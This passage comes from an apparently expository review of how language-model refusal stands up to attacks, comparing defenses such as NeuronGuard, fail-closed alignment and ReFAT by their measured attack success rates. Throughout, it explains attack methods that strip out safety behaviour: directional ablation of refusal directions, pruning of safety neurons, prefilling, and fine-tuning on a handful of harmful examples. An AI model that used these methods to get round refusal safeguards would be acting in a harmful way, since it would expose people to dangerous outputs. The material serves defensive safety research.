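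Updating the list of neurons seems to matter. Replacing the repeated search with SafeNeuron's one-time method raised the success rate in Llama from 4% to 29%. Searching every 800 steps gave 26%, and searching every 50 steps gave 1% but took about three times as long as the standard schedule. DSA did well with a fixed list, perhaps because dropout kept refusal from becoming concentrated in a few new neurons. But even without dropout, DSA allowed harmful answers to at most 38 of 313 prompts (12%), so dropout is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

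Removing parts of NeuronGuard gave a stranger result:

| Version, trained on Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success under pruning | Accuracy on film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only, no neurons off | 71% | 92% |
| Neurons off, but no penalty on the difference | 78% | 89% |
| All losses, but conflicting gradients left alone | 80% | 59% |
| Full method | 4% | 92% |

Switching neurons off without the penalty did slightly worse than plain refusal training, so the full method's success depends on combining the two. *NeuronGuard* presents the penalty as a way to stop the damaged model from giving the right refusal words while its other predictions drift. That could make training more stable, but it doesn't explain why switching neurons off without the penalty gave no benefit.

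Plain refusal training also did far worse here than in the DSA experiments, where it allowed harmful answers to at most 12% of prompts. The DSA experiments trained about three quarters of the model's weights on 2,000 harmful prompts. The NeuronGuard experiments trained small add-on matrices on 750 harmful prompts, all paired with the same kind of short refusal. Lighter training may have left the model dependent on its original refusal neurons, but the base models also differed.

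The pruning attacks also differed. On Qwen2.5-7B, pruning succeeded against SafeNeuron on 58% of prompts in the DSA experiments but on only 21% in NeuronGuard's, although both used StrongREJECT prompts and the same safety classifier. The gap could come from the attack, from differences in training or from both, so comparing DSA's 3% with NeuronGuard's 2% would reveal little about which method is better.

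NeuronGuard was also tested against two attacks designed with knowledge of the method. One copied NeuronGuard's search and removed neurons in five rounds. It succeeded on 9% of prompts against NeuronGuard, 42% against SafeNeuron and 83% against a model without a defense. The other used small nonlinear networks to look for neurons the linear classifiers might have missed. It succeeded on 5%, 33% and 75% of prompts, respectively.

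These tests are useful but probably not the hardest available. Against the undefended model, both attacks succeeded less often than the standard pruning attack, which succeeded 89% of the time. The developers didn't test directional ablation or harmful fine-tuning, so the evidence that NeuronGuard protects against changes inside the model is limited to pruning.

### What NeuronGuard's guarantee assumes

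*NeuronGuard* also includes a theorem stating that the method lowers an upper bound on the attack success rate. It supposes that a layer has *s* safety neurons and that an attacker has the same independent chance *α* of exploiting each one. The chance of exploiting at least one is then:

1 − (1 − *α*)^*s*

If NeuronGuard switches off a share *ρ* of those neurons, the theorem assumes the attacker can use only the remaining (1 − *ρ*)*s*. With 100 neurons and a 1% chance of success on each, switching off 80% of them lowers the chance of at least one success from 63% to 18%. The bound also includes a term for other ways the model could fail. The theorem requires the model's predictions to change little when the selected neurons are off. In this example, the average KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, could be at most about 0.10.

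The proof also assumes that a linear classifier can separate harmful from benign prompts fairly well, and that the selected neurons include at least a minimum share of the true safety neurons. It assumes that the attacker changes only safety neurons, by a limited amount, and that the later layers don't amplify a small change too much. The developers can estimate some of these quantities from data, but nobody knows the true set of safety neurons, and neurons that respond to the same prompts are unlikely to be independent.

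A bigger problem is that the proof assumes the selected neurons stay at zero when people use the model. The reduction comes from the attacker being unable to affect those neurons. But NeuronGuard switches neurons off only during training, and the released model runs with all of them on, so the theorem describes a different model from the one in the experiments. The theorem also compares two upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that attacks succeed less often.

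The formula also conflicts with the idea of redundancy. It counts an attack as successful if the attacker exploits any one neuron, so adding safety neurons raises the chance of success, from 63% with 100 neurons to 87% with 200 in the example. That would make sense if every neuron were necessary for refusal, as in the split arrangement (2, 2, 2). But if any one neuron were enough to produce refusal, the attacker would have to disable all of them. A theorem about redundant refusal would need to bound the damage from removing many neurons at once, as the Cauchy–Schwarz bound does for DSA under its own assumption of local linearity.

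## Refusal directions in released models and in models trained without them

Mathematically, spreading refusal over many neurons should do little against directional ablation, and studies of released models mostly support this. But developers can also train a model to refuse while its refusal directions are missing, and one model trained this way kept refusing after ten directions were removed at once. None of these studies set out to vary dropout, weight decay or load balancing, but they show what a regularizer would have to achieve to protect refusal against directional ablation.

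### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the residual stream over 128 harmful prompts and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. They did this at every layer and at several token positions after the request, and kept the direction that worked best on separate prompts. Removing this direction sharply reduced refusal, and adding it made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous".

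The effect of removing the refusal direction can depend on the system prompt, as in the earlier Llama-2 7B example. Without a system prompt, removing the direction gave attack success rates between 61% and 80% in the six Llama-2 and Qwen models tested on a standard benchmark. With the default system prompt, the Qwen models stayed at about 80%, but Llama-2 13B fell to 6.9% and Llama-2 70B to 4.4%. The Llama-2 prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but Arditi and colleagues doubt that its content fully explains the difference.

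A system prompt of a few sentences restored most of the refusal in models that could no longer represent the refusal direction, so a model can refuse without its main refusal direction. The prompt may trigger refusal through another mechanism, or it may add enough margin to make up for the loss. Neither helps much in practice, since anyone with the weights can leave out the system prompt.

### Many directions can share one weak point

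In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to find more directions that cause refusal when added and compliance when removed, with little effect on harmless answers. They also found cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions, in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone consists of several directions at right angles to each other, plus every mixture of them with no negative weights.

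By definition, removing any single direction in a refusal cone makes the model comply. Refusal therefore depends on every direction in a five-dimensional cone, and the dimensions don't serve as backups for one another.

Suppose a harmful prompt puts 3 points along each of two directions at right angles. Later layers add up the two, and the model refuses if the total exceeds 5. Removing either direction leaves 3 points, which ends refusal. Removing a mixture at an angle *θ* from one of them leaves:

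3 − 3 × sin 2*θ*

This is never more than 3, so every direction between the two removes refusal. The result is a two-dimensional cone with no redundancy, like the earlier split arrangement (2, 2, 2).

If the prompt puts 6 points along each direction, removing either one leaves 6 points, and the model still refuses. But removing a mixture of the two leaves 6 − 6 × sin 2*θ*, which is below the 5 needed for refusal at every angle between about 5° and 85°. So as long as later layers simply add the contributions, removing almost any mixture of the two directions stops the refusal, even though either direction alone is enough to produce it.

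Refusal directions at right angles to each other can still interact. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two such directions, the other became weaker in later layers. They then searched for directions that don't affect each other's strength in any layer, and found several. Removing the first of these stopped Gemma 2 2B from refusing roughly a third of harmful prompts. Removing more of them together worked better, and removing four or more worked better than removing the single direction found by subtracting average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful prompts. If each direction could sustain refusal alone, removing the first would have had no effect, so several directions each seem to contribute part of the margin by which the model refuses.

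Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2026) compared the directions for eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete requests and questions that treat the model as a person. They measured how closely the directions aligned, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning at right angles. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes scored 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and for harmless requests that were wrongly refused scored −0.06. But adding almost any of the eleven directions strongly enough made both models refuse nearly everything, harmful or not, and the choice of direction mostly changed the wording of the refusal.

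Removing directions reduced refusal much more in Gemma than in Llama. Joad and colleagues chose 100 harmful prompts of which the unmodified model refused exactly half. Removing the direction for help with crimes lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 50% to 0%, but Llama's only to 42%. Removing a general safety direction lowered Gemma's rate to 11% and Llama's to 38%. They suggest that Llama has redundant paths to refusal. Reblitz-Richardson also found that Llama-3.1-8B kept about half of its refusals, so refusal may be harder to remove from this model.

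Joad and colleagues took their directions from a fixed middle layer, while Arditi and colleagues searched all layers for the most effective one. A better direction might have removed more of Llama's refusal. Two of the eleven directions raised Llama's refusal rate when removed, to 63% and 64%, so the edits evidently did more than take refusal away.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see what the directions have in common. These are separate networks that rewrite the residual stream as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. At each of three layers in Gemma, the researchers listed the 1,000 features (out of 16,384) that best distinguished each kind of refusal from ordinary answers. Between 421 and 591 features, depending on the layer, appeared on all eleven lists. The researchers propose that refusal has a shared core, plus many specialized features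 that affect its style and subject.

A shared core would explain why one edit can affect every kind of refusal, but the overlap between the eleven lists may be weak evidence for one. The lists contained only about 1,400 to 1,600 different features per layer. If few features are active at the chosen token, long lists will overlap a lot even if many of their features have little to do with refusal.

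Joad and colleagues also cite earlier work with sparse autoencoders that found "hydra" features, which stay dormant until other refusal features are suppressed. The existence of these backups doesn't show that they are strong enough to preserve refusal when an attacker removes a whole direction.

### Training refusal after removing every known direction

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, call ordinary refusal "fail-open", because losing one part of it is enough to make a model comply. When they removed a single direction from four chat models, the models answered between 60% and 92% of 200 harmful prompts. Their alternative, fail-closed alignment, trains a model in up to ten rounds. Each round has three steps:

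1. Find a direction whose removal makes the current model comply, using the search method of Wollschläger and colleagues.
2. Remove that direction and all those from earlier rounds, at every layer and token.
3. Train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts under this damage, and to answer 4,700 harmless prompts as the original model did, with nothing removed.

The second step removes the directions' whole span, which includes every mixture of them. If the columns of a matrix *Q* are directions at right angles that cover the span, the residual stream *h* becomes:

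*h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*

In the earlier example with two directions, this would leave no component along either one, so the model could refuse only by using something outside their span.

If training removed only the latest direction, a model could learn to refuse along two directions and use whichever one was still available. It would never need to learn a third, and removing both would stop it from refusing.

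Coalson and Hong trained two versions of Llama-3-8B, one with only the latest refusal direction removed during training and one with the whole span of directions removed. When they then removed all ten directions found during each training run, the first version answered 97% of harmful prompts and the second answered 1%.

Coalson and Hong also added each direction separately while the models processed harmless prompts. In both models, five of the ten directions each lowered the share of prompts answered to below 80%. Both models therefore had several directions that could cause refusal, but only one could refuse without them, a difference that counting directions would not have predicted. This is the clearest evidence that a model can have many refusal directions without functional redundancy.

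The 1% figure mainly shows that the training carried over to new prompts, because by the end of the tenth round the model had trained under exactly the damage used in the test. A harder test is to search for a new direction in the finished model and remove it. This gave an attack success rate of 17%, compared with 93% for the original Llama-3-8B. The finished model's refusal still depends on directions to some extent, but no single direction found in it accounts for most of its refusal.

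It is unclear what carries refusal instead. The first five directions were two to three times as active on harmful prompts as on harmless ones, while the last five were barely active. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds taught the model to refuse through nonlinear mechanisms that a search for directions misses. That would fit the mathematics, which does not rule out protection when later layers respond nonlinearly.

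The test also doesn't show that the ten directions can replace one another, because most of the model's refusal might have moved outside them. Removing the mechanisms outside the ten directions while keeping the ten would show whether they are enough by themselves, but finding those mechanisms would first require a method that can detect nonlinear ones. An easier test would be to remove the new direction together with the original ten.

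Jailbreak results hint that the directions are not fully independent. Two kinds of jailbreak reduced activity along the first two directions by 53–58% and along the next three by 25–45%. Coalson and Hong emphasize that no attack suppressed all five completely. But one disguised prompt weakened all five, which usually shouldn't happen if the directions are fully independent.

More rounds lowered the average success rate of four jailbreaks in Gemma-2 2B, from 54.8% to 1.2% by the seventh round. Removing only the latest direction in each round left the rate about five times as high as the full method did. Side effects were small in Llama-3-8B, which answered 92% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, down from 98%.

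These experiments also happen to compare training with and without dropout. Coalson and Hong trained each of two models in two ways, by updating all the weights and by training small add-on matrices. They list 5% dropout for the add-on matrices and none for full training, and attack success rates differed by at most about 0.6 percentage points between the two methods. However, the add-on matrices had only about 5% as many parameters as the full model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropout.

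### Simpler training sometimes does as well

Coalson and Hong compared their method with four others. Augmented refusal training fine-tunes a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. Continuous adversarial training and latent adversarial training search for small changes to the model's internal numbers that make a harmful reply more likely, and train the model to refuse despite them. Continuous adversarial training changes the numbers representing the input tokens, and latent adversarial training changes the residual stream in later layers.

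DeepRefusal is the method most similar to dropout. It removes the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens while the model learns to refuse. Unlike dropout, it targets a direction already known to matter for refusal.

The table shows attack success rates after one direction is removed from each finished model. In each cell, the first rate is for a direction found by subtracting averages, and the second is for a direction found by gradient search.

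| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.5%, 63.5% | 92.0%, 93.0% | 91.0%, 93.0% | 60.0%, 44.0% |
| Augmented refusal | 1.0%, 6.5% | 2.0%, 16.0% | 1.5%, 4.5% | 42.5%, 22.5% |
| Continuous adversarial | 0.0%, 3.5% | 0.0%, 13.5% | 0.5%, 1.0% | 0.0%, 25.0% |
| Latent adversarial | 7.0%, 3.0% | 51.5%, 23.5% | 56.5%, 37.0% | 0.0%, 0.5% |
| DeepRefusal | 1.0%, 2.5% | 16.0%, 37.5% | 0.0%, 22.0% | 9.0%, 6.5% |
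| Fail-closed | 1.5%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 17.0% | 0.0%, 1.5% | 0.0%, 0.0% |

Fail-closed training had the lowest average, 2.5%, but several simpler methods matched it on particular models. On Llama-3 8B, continuous adversarial training did slightly better and augmented refusal training slightly worse. With 200 prompts, a gap of one percentage point is two answers. So a model can withstand the loss of one direction without being trained against ten.

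However, some of the models that tied with fail-closed training refused many more harmless prompts. On Llama-3 8B, the model with augmented refusal training answered only 26% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, and the one with continuous adversarial training answered 18%, compared with 92% for fail-closed training. Those two models may have withstood ablation because they refused far more often in general, which would reflect a larger margin and not necessarily redundancy. The tie between latent adversarial training and fail-closed training on Gemma-2 9B is fairer, because those models answered similar shares of the harmless prompts (74% and 76%).

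Augmented refusal training had the opposite problem on Gemma-2 9B. The model answered all the harmless prompts, but removing one direction still easily broke its refusals. A jailbreak that reverses the order of the words in a request succeeded 82% of the time, the same rate as before training. Coalson and Hong found that this jailbreak reduced activity along the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring that activity cut the success rate to zero, whereas adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. After training, the model's refusals evidently still depended on one direction.

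DeepRefusal's results are discouraging for the idea that random removal encourages redundancy. DeepRefusal removed a refusal direction during training and augmented refusal training didn't, yet DeepRefusal did worse against both directions on Llama-3 8B. Across the four models, both methods averaged about 12%. They also differ in their training data and other details, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of random removal.

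One possible reason is that randomly removing the direction during training rarely removes it from every layer at once. If each of 32 layers independently lost it with probability one half, all 32 would lose it together only about once in 4 billion passes. In nearly every pass, the model could still read the direction in some layer, or write it again after a layer that had lost it. Training would then reward the model for writing the same direction again, which doesn't help when the direction is removed from every layer. Ordinary dropout has a similar weakness, because it almost never removes all the neurons that write along a direction.

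Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) removes the refusal direction from all the chosen layers at once. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) recomputed the direction every four training steps and removed it in a random share of training passes on harmful prompts. They compared ReFAT with plain refusal training, continuous and latent adversarial training, and R2D2, which trains a model on a continually updated pool of jailbreak prompts. The table shows attack success after they removed the refusal direction.

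| Training | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.3% | 85.6% | 92.8% |
| Plain refusal | 50.8% | 70.0% | 44.2% |
| R2D2 | 43.9% | 44.6% | not tested |
| Continuous adversarial | 36.5% | 67.2% | 64.4% |
| Latent adversarial | 45.0% | not tested | not tested |
| ReFAT | 10.4% | 21.1% | 18.8% |

ReFAT was the only method that protected all three models well. After the attack, the ReFAT version of Llama-3 8B gave harmful answers 10.4% of the time, the same rate as the original model without an attack. Its scores on tests of general knowledge and harmless requests barely dropped.

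But Yu and colleagues removed only one direction at a time. ReFAT trains against the current direction without also removing earlier ones, much like the version of fail-closed training that reached 97% after all ten directions were removed, so a ReFAT model might fail the same test. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because they couldn't reliably reproduce its published results.

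The two studies got different results for continuous adversarial training. After one direction was removed from Llama-3 8B trained this way, attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time in Yu and colleagues' tests but 0% or 13.5% in Coalson and Hong's. Different removal methods may explain part of the gap. Coalson and Hong set the model's activity along the direction to zero, while Yu and colleagues set it to the average for harmless prompts because zero had noticeably damaged performance in early trials. Coalson and Hong didn't report general ability after ablation, so some of their lowest figures may reflect damaged models rather than robust refusal.

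### Adversarial training can leave refusal in one place

After latent adversarial training on Llama-3 8B, removing one direction succeeded about half the time in both studies (45.0% and 51.5%), although they removed it in different ways. The training might be expected to spread refusal because it attacks the residual stream itself. It likely falls short because its changes to the residual stream are small. A model can learn to withstand a small push along its refusal direction by making its response stronger, without learning to refuse when the direction is gone.

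Neither study counted the directions that carried refusal before and after latent adversarial training, so it is harder to tell whether the training concentrates refusal or merely fails to spread it. Resistance to ablation didn't get worse in any of the models tested, which is some evidence against greater concentration. Gemma-2 9B's strong resistance also shows that the training doesn't always leave one critical direction.

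Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, studied R2D2 more closely. They trained Mistral-7B with it and tracked the direction that best controlled refusal, among directions whose removal barely changed the model's predictions on safe prompts. They also attacked the model with GCG, a method that searches for text to add to a harmful prompt. They used one fixed set of the resulting prompts at every checkpoint and created a new set for each of three checkpoints.

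| Training step | Attack success, fixed prompts | Attack success, new prompts | Safe prompts refused | Layer of best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 23 |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 0 |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 0 |

At step 50, the model looked perfectly safe only because it refused everything, and it gave no useful answers to 60 harmless questions. As it became more useful, it also became easier to attack. Meanwhile, the best refusal direction moved from a late layer to the earliest one. A measure of how many dimensions the candidate directions occupied stayed near 1.24, where 1 would mean a single direction. R2D2 therefore moved refusal without spreading it over more directions, and Lan and colleagues found no evidence of fail-closed redundancy.

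This measure could miss some kinds of spread, because Lan and colleagues calculated each candidate direction from averages over many harmful prompts. If refusals of weapons requests used one direction and refusals of fraud requests another, the averages would blend them into one.

Removing directions late in training lowered attack success, the opposite of the usual effect, but these results are not signs of robust refusal. At step 500, removing the best direction lowered attack success on the fixed prompts from 25.0% to 0.3%. Removing the three leading directions at the same layer lowered it to zero, but the share of safe prompts refused rose from 22.8% to 96.8%, and clearly helpful answers fell from 25% to 3%. At step 50, the same kind of removal ended refusals of safe prompts, but the model then produced only empty or nonsensical text.

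The study covered one model and one training run of each kind, and it removed directions at only a single layer. Yu and colleagues removed them throughout the model and found R2D2 still vulnerable on Mistral, at 44.6%. Together, the results suggest that training on jailbreak prompts does little to make a model develop a second way of refusing.

### Protection against pruning and prefilled answers

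Fail-closed training also made models more resistant to pruning attacks, although the training did not include pruning. Coalson and Hong pruned weights using the approach of Wei and colleagues. In three of the four original models, pruning raised attack success to at least 85% while reducing accuracy on ordinary tasks by less than 8%. After fail-closed training, attack success did not pass 85% until accuracy had dropped by about 19%. The fail-closed Llama-3-8B reached only 78% attack success when accuracy had dropped by nearly 25%.

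This makes training against directional ablation look more widely useful than training against pruning, since DSA substantially reduced the success of directional ablation in only one of two models. A plausible reason for the difference is that replacement neurons can write along an old direction, but a replacement direction needs some weights to produce and respond to it, and those may differ from the original ones. However, the pruning test counted any reply that didn't begin with a refusal as a success, so some successes may have been gibberish.

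In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first few words of the model's reply, such as an agreement to help, and lets the model continue. Fail-closed training lowered the attack's average success rate across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, and three of the models stayed at or below 5.5%. But Llama-3-8B still answered harmfully 83.5% to 87.5% of the time, depending on how many tokens the attacker supplied.

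This is the same model that answered only 1% of harmful prompts with ten directions removed. Its refusal may use many components that all act before the reply begins, in which case a prefilled answer would bypass all of them. Fail-closed training teaches the model to begin with a refusal, but not to start refusing once it has begun to comply. Augmented refusal training teaches the latter, so combining the two might help.

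Coalson and Hong did not test models that reason before they reply, and they warn that such models may refuse through different, nonlinear mechanisms. GPT-OSS-20B may be an example, since it kept most of its refusals when one direction was missing.

### What training data alone achieves

A developer could also try to make a model's refusal robust by changing only its training data. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* compared six versions of SmolLM2-1.7B from an earlier project on safer pretraining data. One version was trained on the raw data, and another only on text that a classifier had rated safe. The others added some combination of harmful text rewritten as educational material, tags that marked harmful content, and examples of refusal.

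The researchers gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, before and after removing one direction. The version with filtered and rewritten text refused harmful prompts most often before the removal but lost many of those refusals afterward. Adding either tags or refusal examples reduced this loss, and the version with all the ingredients lost the least. The ingredients teach the model about harm in several ways, which could give it more than one basis for refusing.

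A high refusal rate before an attack is also a poor guide to durability. One of the fragile versions had the highest starting rate, so a model that refuses more prompts doesn't necessarily refuse each one by a larger margin.

But the way the paper finds the direction casts doubt on the result. It describes subtracting the harmful average from the activations on harmful prompts, and the harmless average from those on harmless prompts, before looking for the direction of greatest variation. Taken literally, this removes the average difference between the two groups, which Arditi and colleagues used to find the refusal direction. The remaining variation might reflect the prompts' topics or lengths. The edit reduced refusal in several models but had no effect on Qwen3-14B. A version of SmolLM2 that kept refusing after this edit might still stop refusing if the edit used a better-chosen direction.

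The test also used only 50 harmful prompts, so random error alone can be around 7 percentage points in each measured refusal rate, enough to obscure differences between similar versions. The six models are public, so researchers could repeat the test with more prompts and the directions used by Arditi and colleagues, without new pretraining.

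## Whether spread-out refusal survives fine-tuning

Pruning and directional ablation remove the parts of a model that an attacker has chosen, so refusal can survive if other parts still produce it. Fine-tuning can change all of those parts at once. Redundancy is therefore a much weaker defense against fine-tuning, and under simple assumptions it speeds up the loss of refusal.

### Why copies don't slow gradient descent

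Take the earlier sum for the refusal margin on one harmful prompt, leave out *b*, and write each neuron's contribution as its activation *x*ⱼ times a weight *w*ⱼ:

*r* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + …

An attacker uses gradient descent on the weights to lower *r*. The gradient for each weight is *x*ⱼ, so with learning rate *η*, one step lowers each weight by *ηx*ⱼ. The margin then falls by:

*η* × (*x*₁² + *x*₂² + *x*₃² + …)

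Every active neuron adds to this sum because it gives the attacker one more weight to change. The table shows four arrangements with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Arrangement | Activation of each | Weight of each | Starting margin | Margin lost per step | Steps until it is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Ten neurons sharing the margin | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
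| Ten full copies | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Ten quieter neurons sharing the margin | 0.32 | 3.2 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |

During fine-tuning, ten neurons that share a margin of 10 lose it ten times as fast as one neuron would, although they withstand pruning far better. Ten full copies of the neuron start with ten times the margin and also lose it ten times as fast, so they last as long as one. Spreading the same margin over more neurons leaves the rate of loss unchanged only if the activations shrink enough to keep the sum of their squares the same.

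Dropout doesn't favor neurons with small activations over neurons with large ones, because each neuron contributes 1 to the margin in both arrangements. If the activations are fixed, weight decay favors the neurons with large activations, because their squared weights add up to 10 instead of 100. Fine-tuning destroys this arrangement fastest. But in a real network, weight decay also shrinks the weights that produce the activations, so this effect may disappear.

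The toy model leaves out several things. Most fine-tuning uses AdamW, which moves each weight by roughly the same amount however small its gradient is. The ten quieter neurons would then last about 32 steps instead of 100, which makes spreading look worse. Saturation could have the opposite effect and slow the start of the attack, because it brings the slopes of redundant neurons close to zero. An attacker can also leave the refusal weights alone and strengthen compliance, in which case only the size of the margin matters.

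The toy model also uses the same prompt for training and measurement. If the training prompt is different and produces activations *z*ⱼ, the margin on the original prompt falls by *η* times the sum of *x*ⱼ*z*ⱼ. Training on one harmful request therefore lowers the margin on another if both activate the same neurons. A harmless request would hardly activate them, so training on it should leave refusal almost intact. But real models often lose much of their refusal after harmless training, which suggests that the training changes more than the weights of the refusal neurons.

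### Fine-tuning can override refusal without erasing it

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this accidental loss in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned all the weights on 100 ordinary instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset. They did this to each released model and to two versions with extra safety training, one on 256 examples and one on about 10,000.

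| Starting model | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 6.2% | 75.4% | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| With 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 0% | 72.4% |
| With about 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 0% | 67.5% |

The percentages are attack success rates. Extra safety training reduced the starting rate to zero, but only one of the four retrained models then held up better than the released model it came from.

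The fine-tuning was fairly aggressive. In only about 25 updates, the released Llama model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Qwen's score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%, so general damage doesn't fully explain the loss of refusal.

The researchers looked for what had changed inside the Llama model by converting its internal state after each layer into token scores and comparing the strongest refusal word with the strongest compliance word at the start of the reply. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and further. This resembles the earlier example in which fine-tuning leaves all three neurons working and raises the pull toward complying.

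Guo and colleagues also copied the safe model's internal state into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time. Copying the last layer's state restored 96.9% of the refusal margin, but a nearly full recovery is almost guaranteed at that point because the model only has to convert the state into token scores. Copying earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it suggests that changes in the late layers help to override refusal.

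Refusal is easy to restore, which is better evidence that it survives in some form. After the 100-example fine-tuning, training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary examples. Even without retraining, starting each reply with "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* uses a different approach and similarly proposes that fine-tuning moves safety behavior to less influential parts of the weights instead of erasing it.

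However, a model can start to refuse and still comply. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful code and examined 32 requests where the model still assigned a probability of at least 0.9 to opening with a refusal. In 22 cases, it began by refusing and then produced harmful content. A margin measured only at the first word can therefore overstate how much refusal is left.

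Tian and colleagues also selected neurons that were more active on harmful requests, and tracked between 1,498 and 4,524 of them in each of five models. Harmful fine-tuning lowered the activity of 44% to 55% of these neurons. The researchers describe this as suppression, but random changes would also lower about half. The fine-tuned models answered most harmful requests, so the attack evidently didn't need to lower the activity of most of these neurons. Giving a model more of them might not have protected it.

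### Freezing layers moves the damage

If refusal depends on particular layers, a defender might protect it by keeping those layers fixed during fine-tuning. Lee, Lee and colleagues tested this on six chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026). Unlike Guo and colleagues, they studied deliberate attacks by training the models on 5 to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers.

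To find the depth at which the attacked model could still recover, they first replaced its whole internal state with the original model's at one layer per test, both while it processed the prompt and at every step of the reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, doing this at layer 12 restored at most 5% of refusals. At layer 15, it restored refusal on 77% to 91% of prompts, even though the attack had also changed the layers above. This suggested that the important damage was at or below layer 15.

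The researchers then froze the first 18 of the model's 32 layers, more than enough to cover that region, and repeated the attack with 100 examples. The model refused at most 1% of harmful prompts, compared with 92% to 96% before the attack. A new search found that the recovery depth had moved up to layer 27 or 28. The other five models also lost their refusals, and in each the recovery depth was above the frozen layers.

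The attack could break refusal in many places, so a defender couldn't tell where to protect refusal from where it seemed to break. With only the lowest four layers trainable, the attack reduced refusal to between 0% and 32% in all six models. With only the last one or two layers trainable, it reduced refusal to 13% or less in four models, but refusal stayed between 33% and 96% in the two OLMo-2 models.

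*Safety Anchor* attributes this kind of failure to redundancy. It argues that large models have so many alternative pathways that attackers can get around restrictions on their internal workings, so it constrains the last step before the output instead. On this view, redundancy helps the attacker because the model has many possible routes to compliance as well as to refusal.

Lee and colleagues' results also seem to conflict with Guo and colleagues' emphasis on late layers, but the experiments differ. Guo and colleagues used harmless data and changed every weight, while Lee and colleagues used harmful data and mostly trained small add-on matrices in the attention layers. Guo and colleagues also copied the internal state at only one token position, so later layers could still read damaged information from the rest of the prompt. This may have made the earlier layers look less important.

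Freezing made the attacked models somewhat less harmful. Some replies contained no recognizable refusal but were only warnings or comments that gave the attacker nothing useful. These made up 30% of the total with freezing and 7% without.

Freezing also worked well against small amounts of harmful data. Five harmful examples cut Llama's refusal rate to 5% or less without freezing, but the frozen version still refused 91% to 96% of prompts. The protection was gone by 25 examples. After training on a mixed dataset of 100 examples, the frozen model kept 74% to 92% of its refusals when 5% of the examples were harmful, but only 8% to 14% when 15% were. A company could use freezing to protect customers whose data contains a few harmful examples by accident, but it wouldn't stop an attacker, who can include more.

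A separate experiment showed that spreading can help the attacker more directly, by making the loss of refusal harder to undo. Lee and colleagues tried to repair attacked models by removing the two strongest components of the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. This restored refusal to between 76% and 100% in four models after short attacks. But when the attack included a regularizer that spread the change over more components, the repaired Llama model refused nothing.

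### Regularizers during ordinary fine-tuning

The best-controlled evidence on how ordinary fine-tuning settings affect refusal comes from Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on two sets of harmless instructions, Dolly and Alpaca, and then gave it 520 harmful requests. In the table, usefulness is a score from 1 to 10 on an instruction-following test.

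| Training | Attack success, Dolly | Usefulness, Dolly | Attack success, Alpaca | Usefulness, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 16.0% | 4.46 | 18.5% | 4.98 |
| Penalty on distance from original weights | 14.4% | 3.81 | 18.5% | 4.13 |
| Tuned learning rate, batch size and length | 4.6% | 4.89 | 8.1% | 4.67 |
| Weight averaging | 2.7% | 4.33 | 3.1% | 5.38 |

The penalty on distance from the original weights barely helped. It prevented eight of the 83 harmful answers after training on Dolly and none after training on Alpaca, and it made the model less useful both times. The other changes worked much better. On Dolly, the attack success rate was 3.7% with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, and 9.6% with a limit on the size of each gradient.

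Penalizing all changes to the original weights may fail because it restrains useful changes as well as damaging ones. *AsFT* (2025) penalizes only changes in directions that it associates with harmful behavior. As this penalty grew, harmfulness fell and the model kept its accuracy on the new task. Penalizing a different direction left harmfulness high at every penalty strength.

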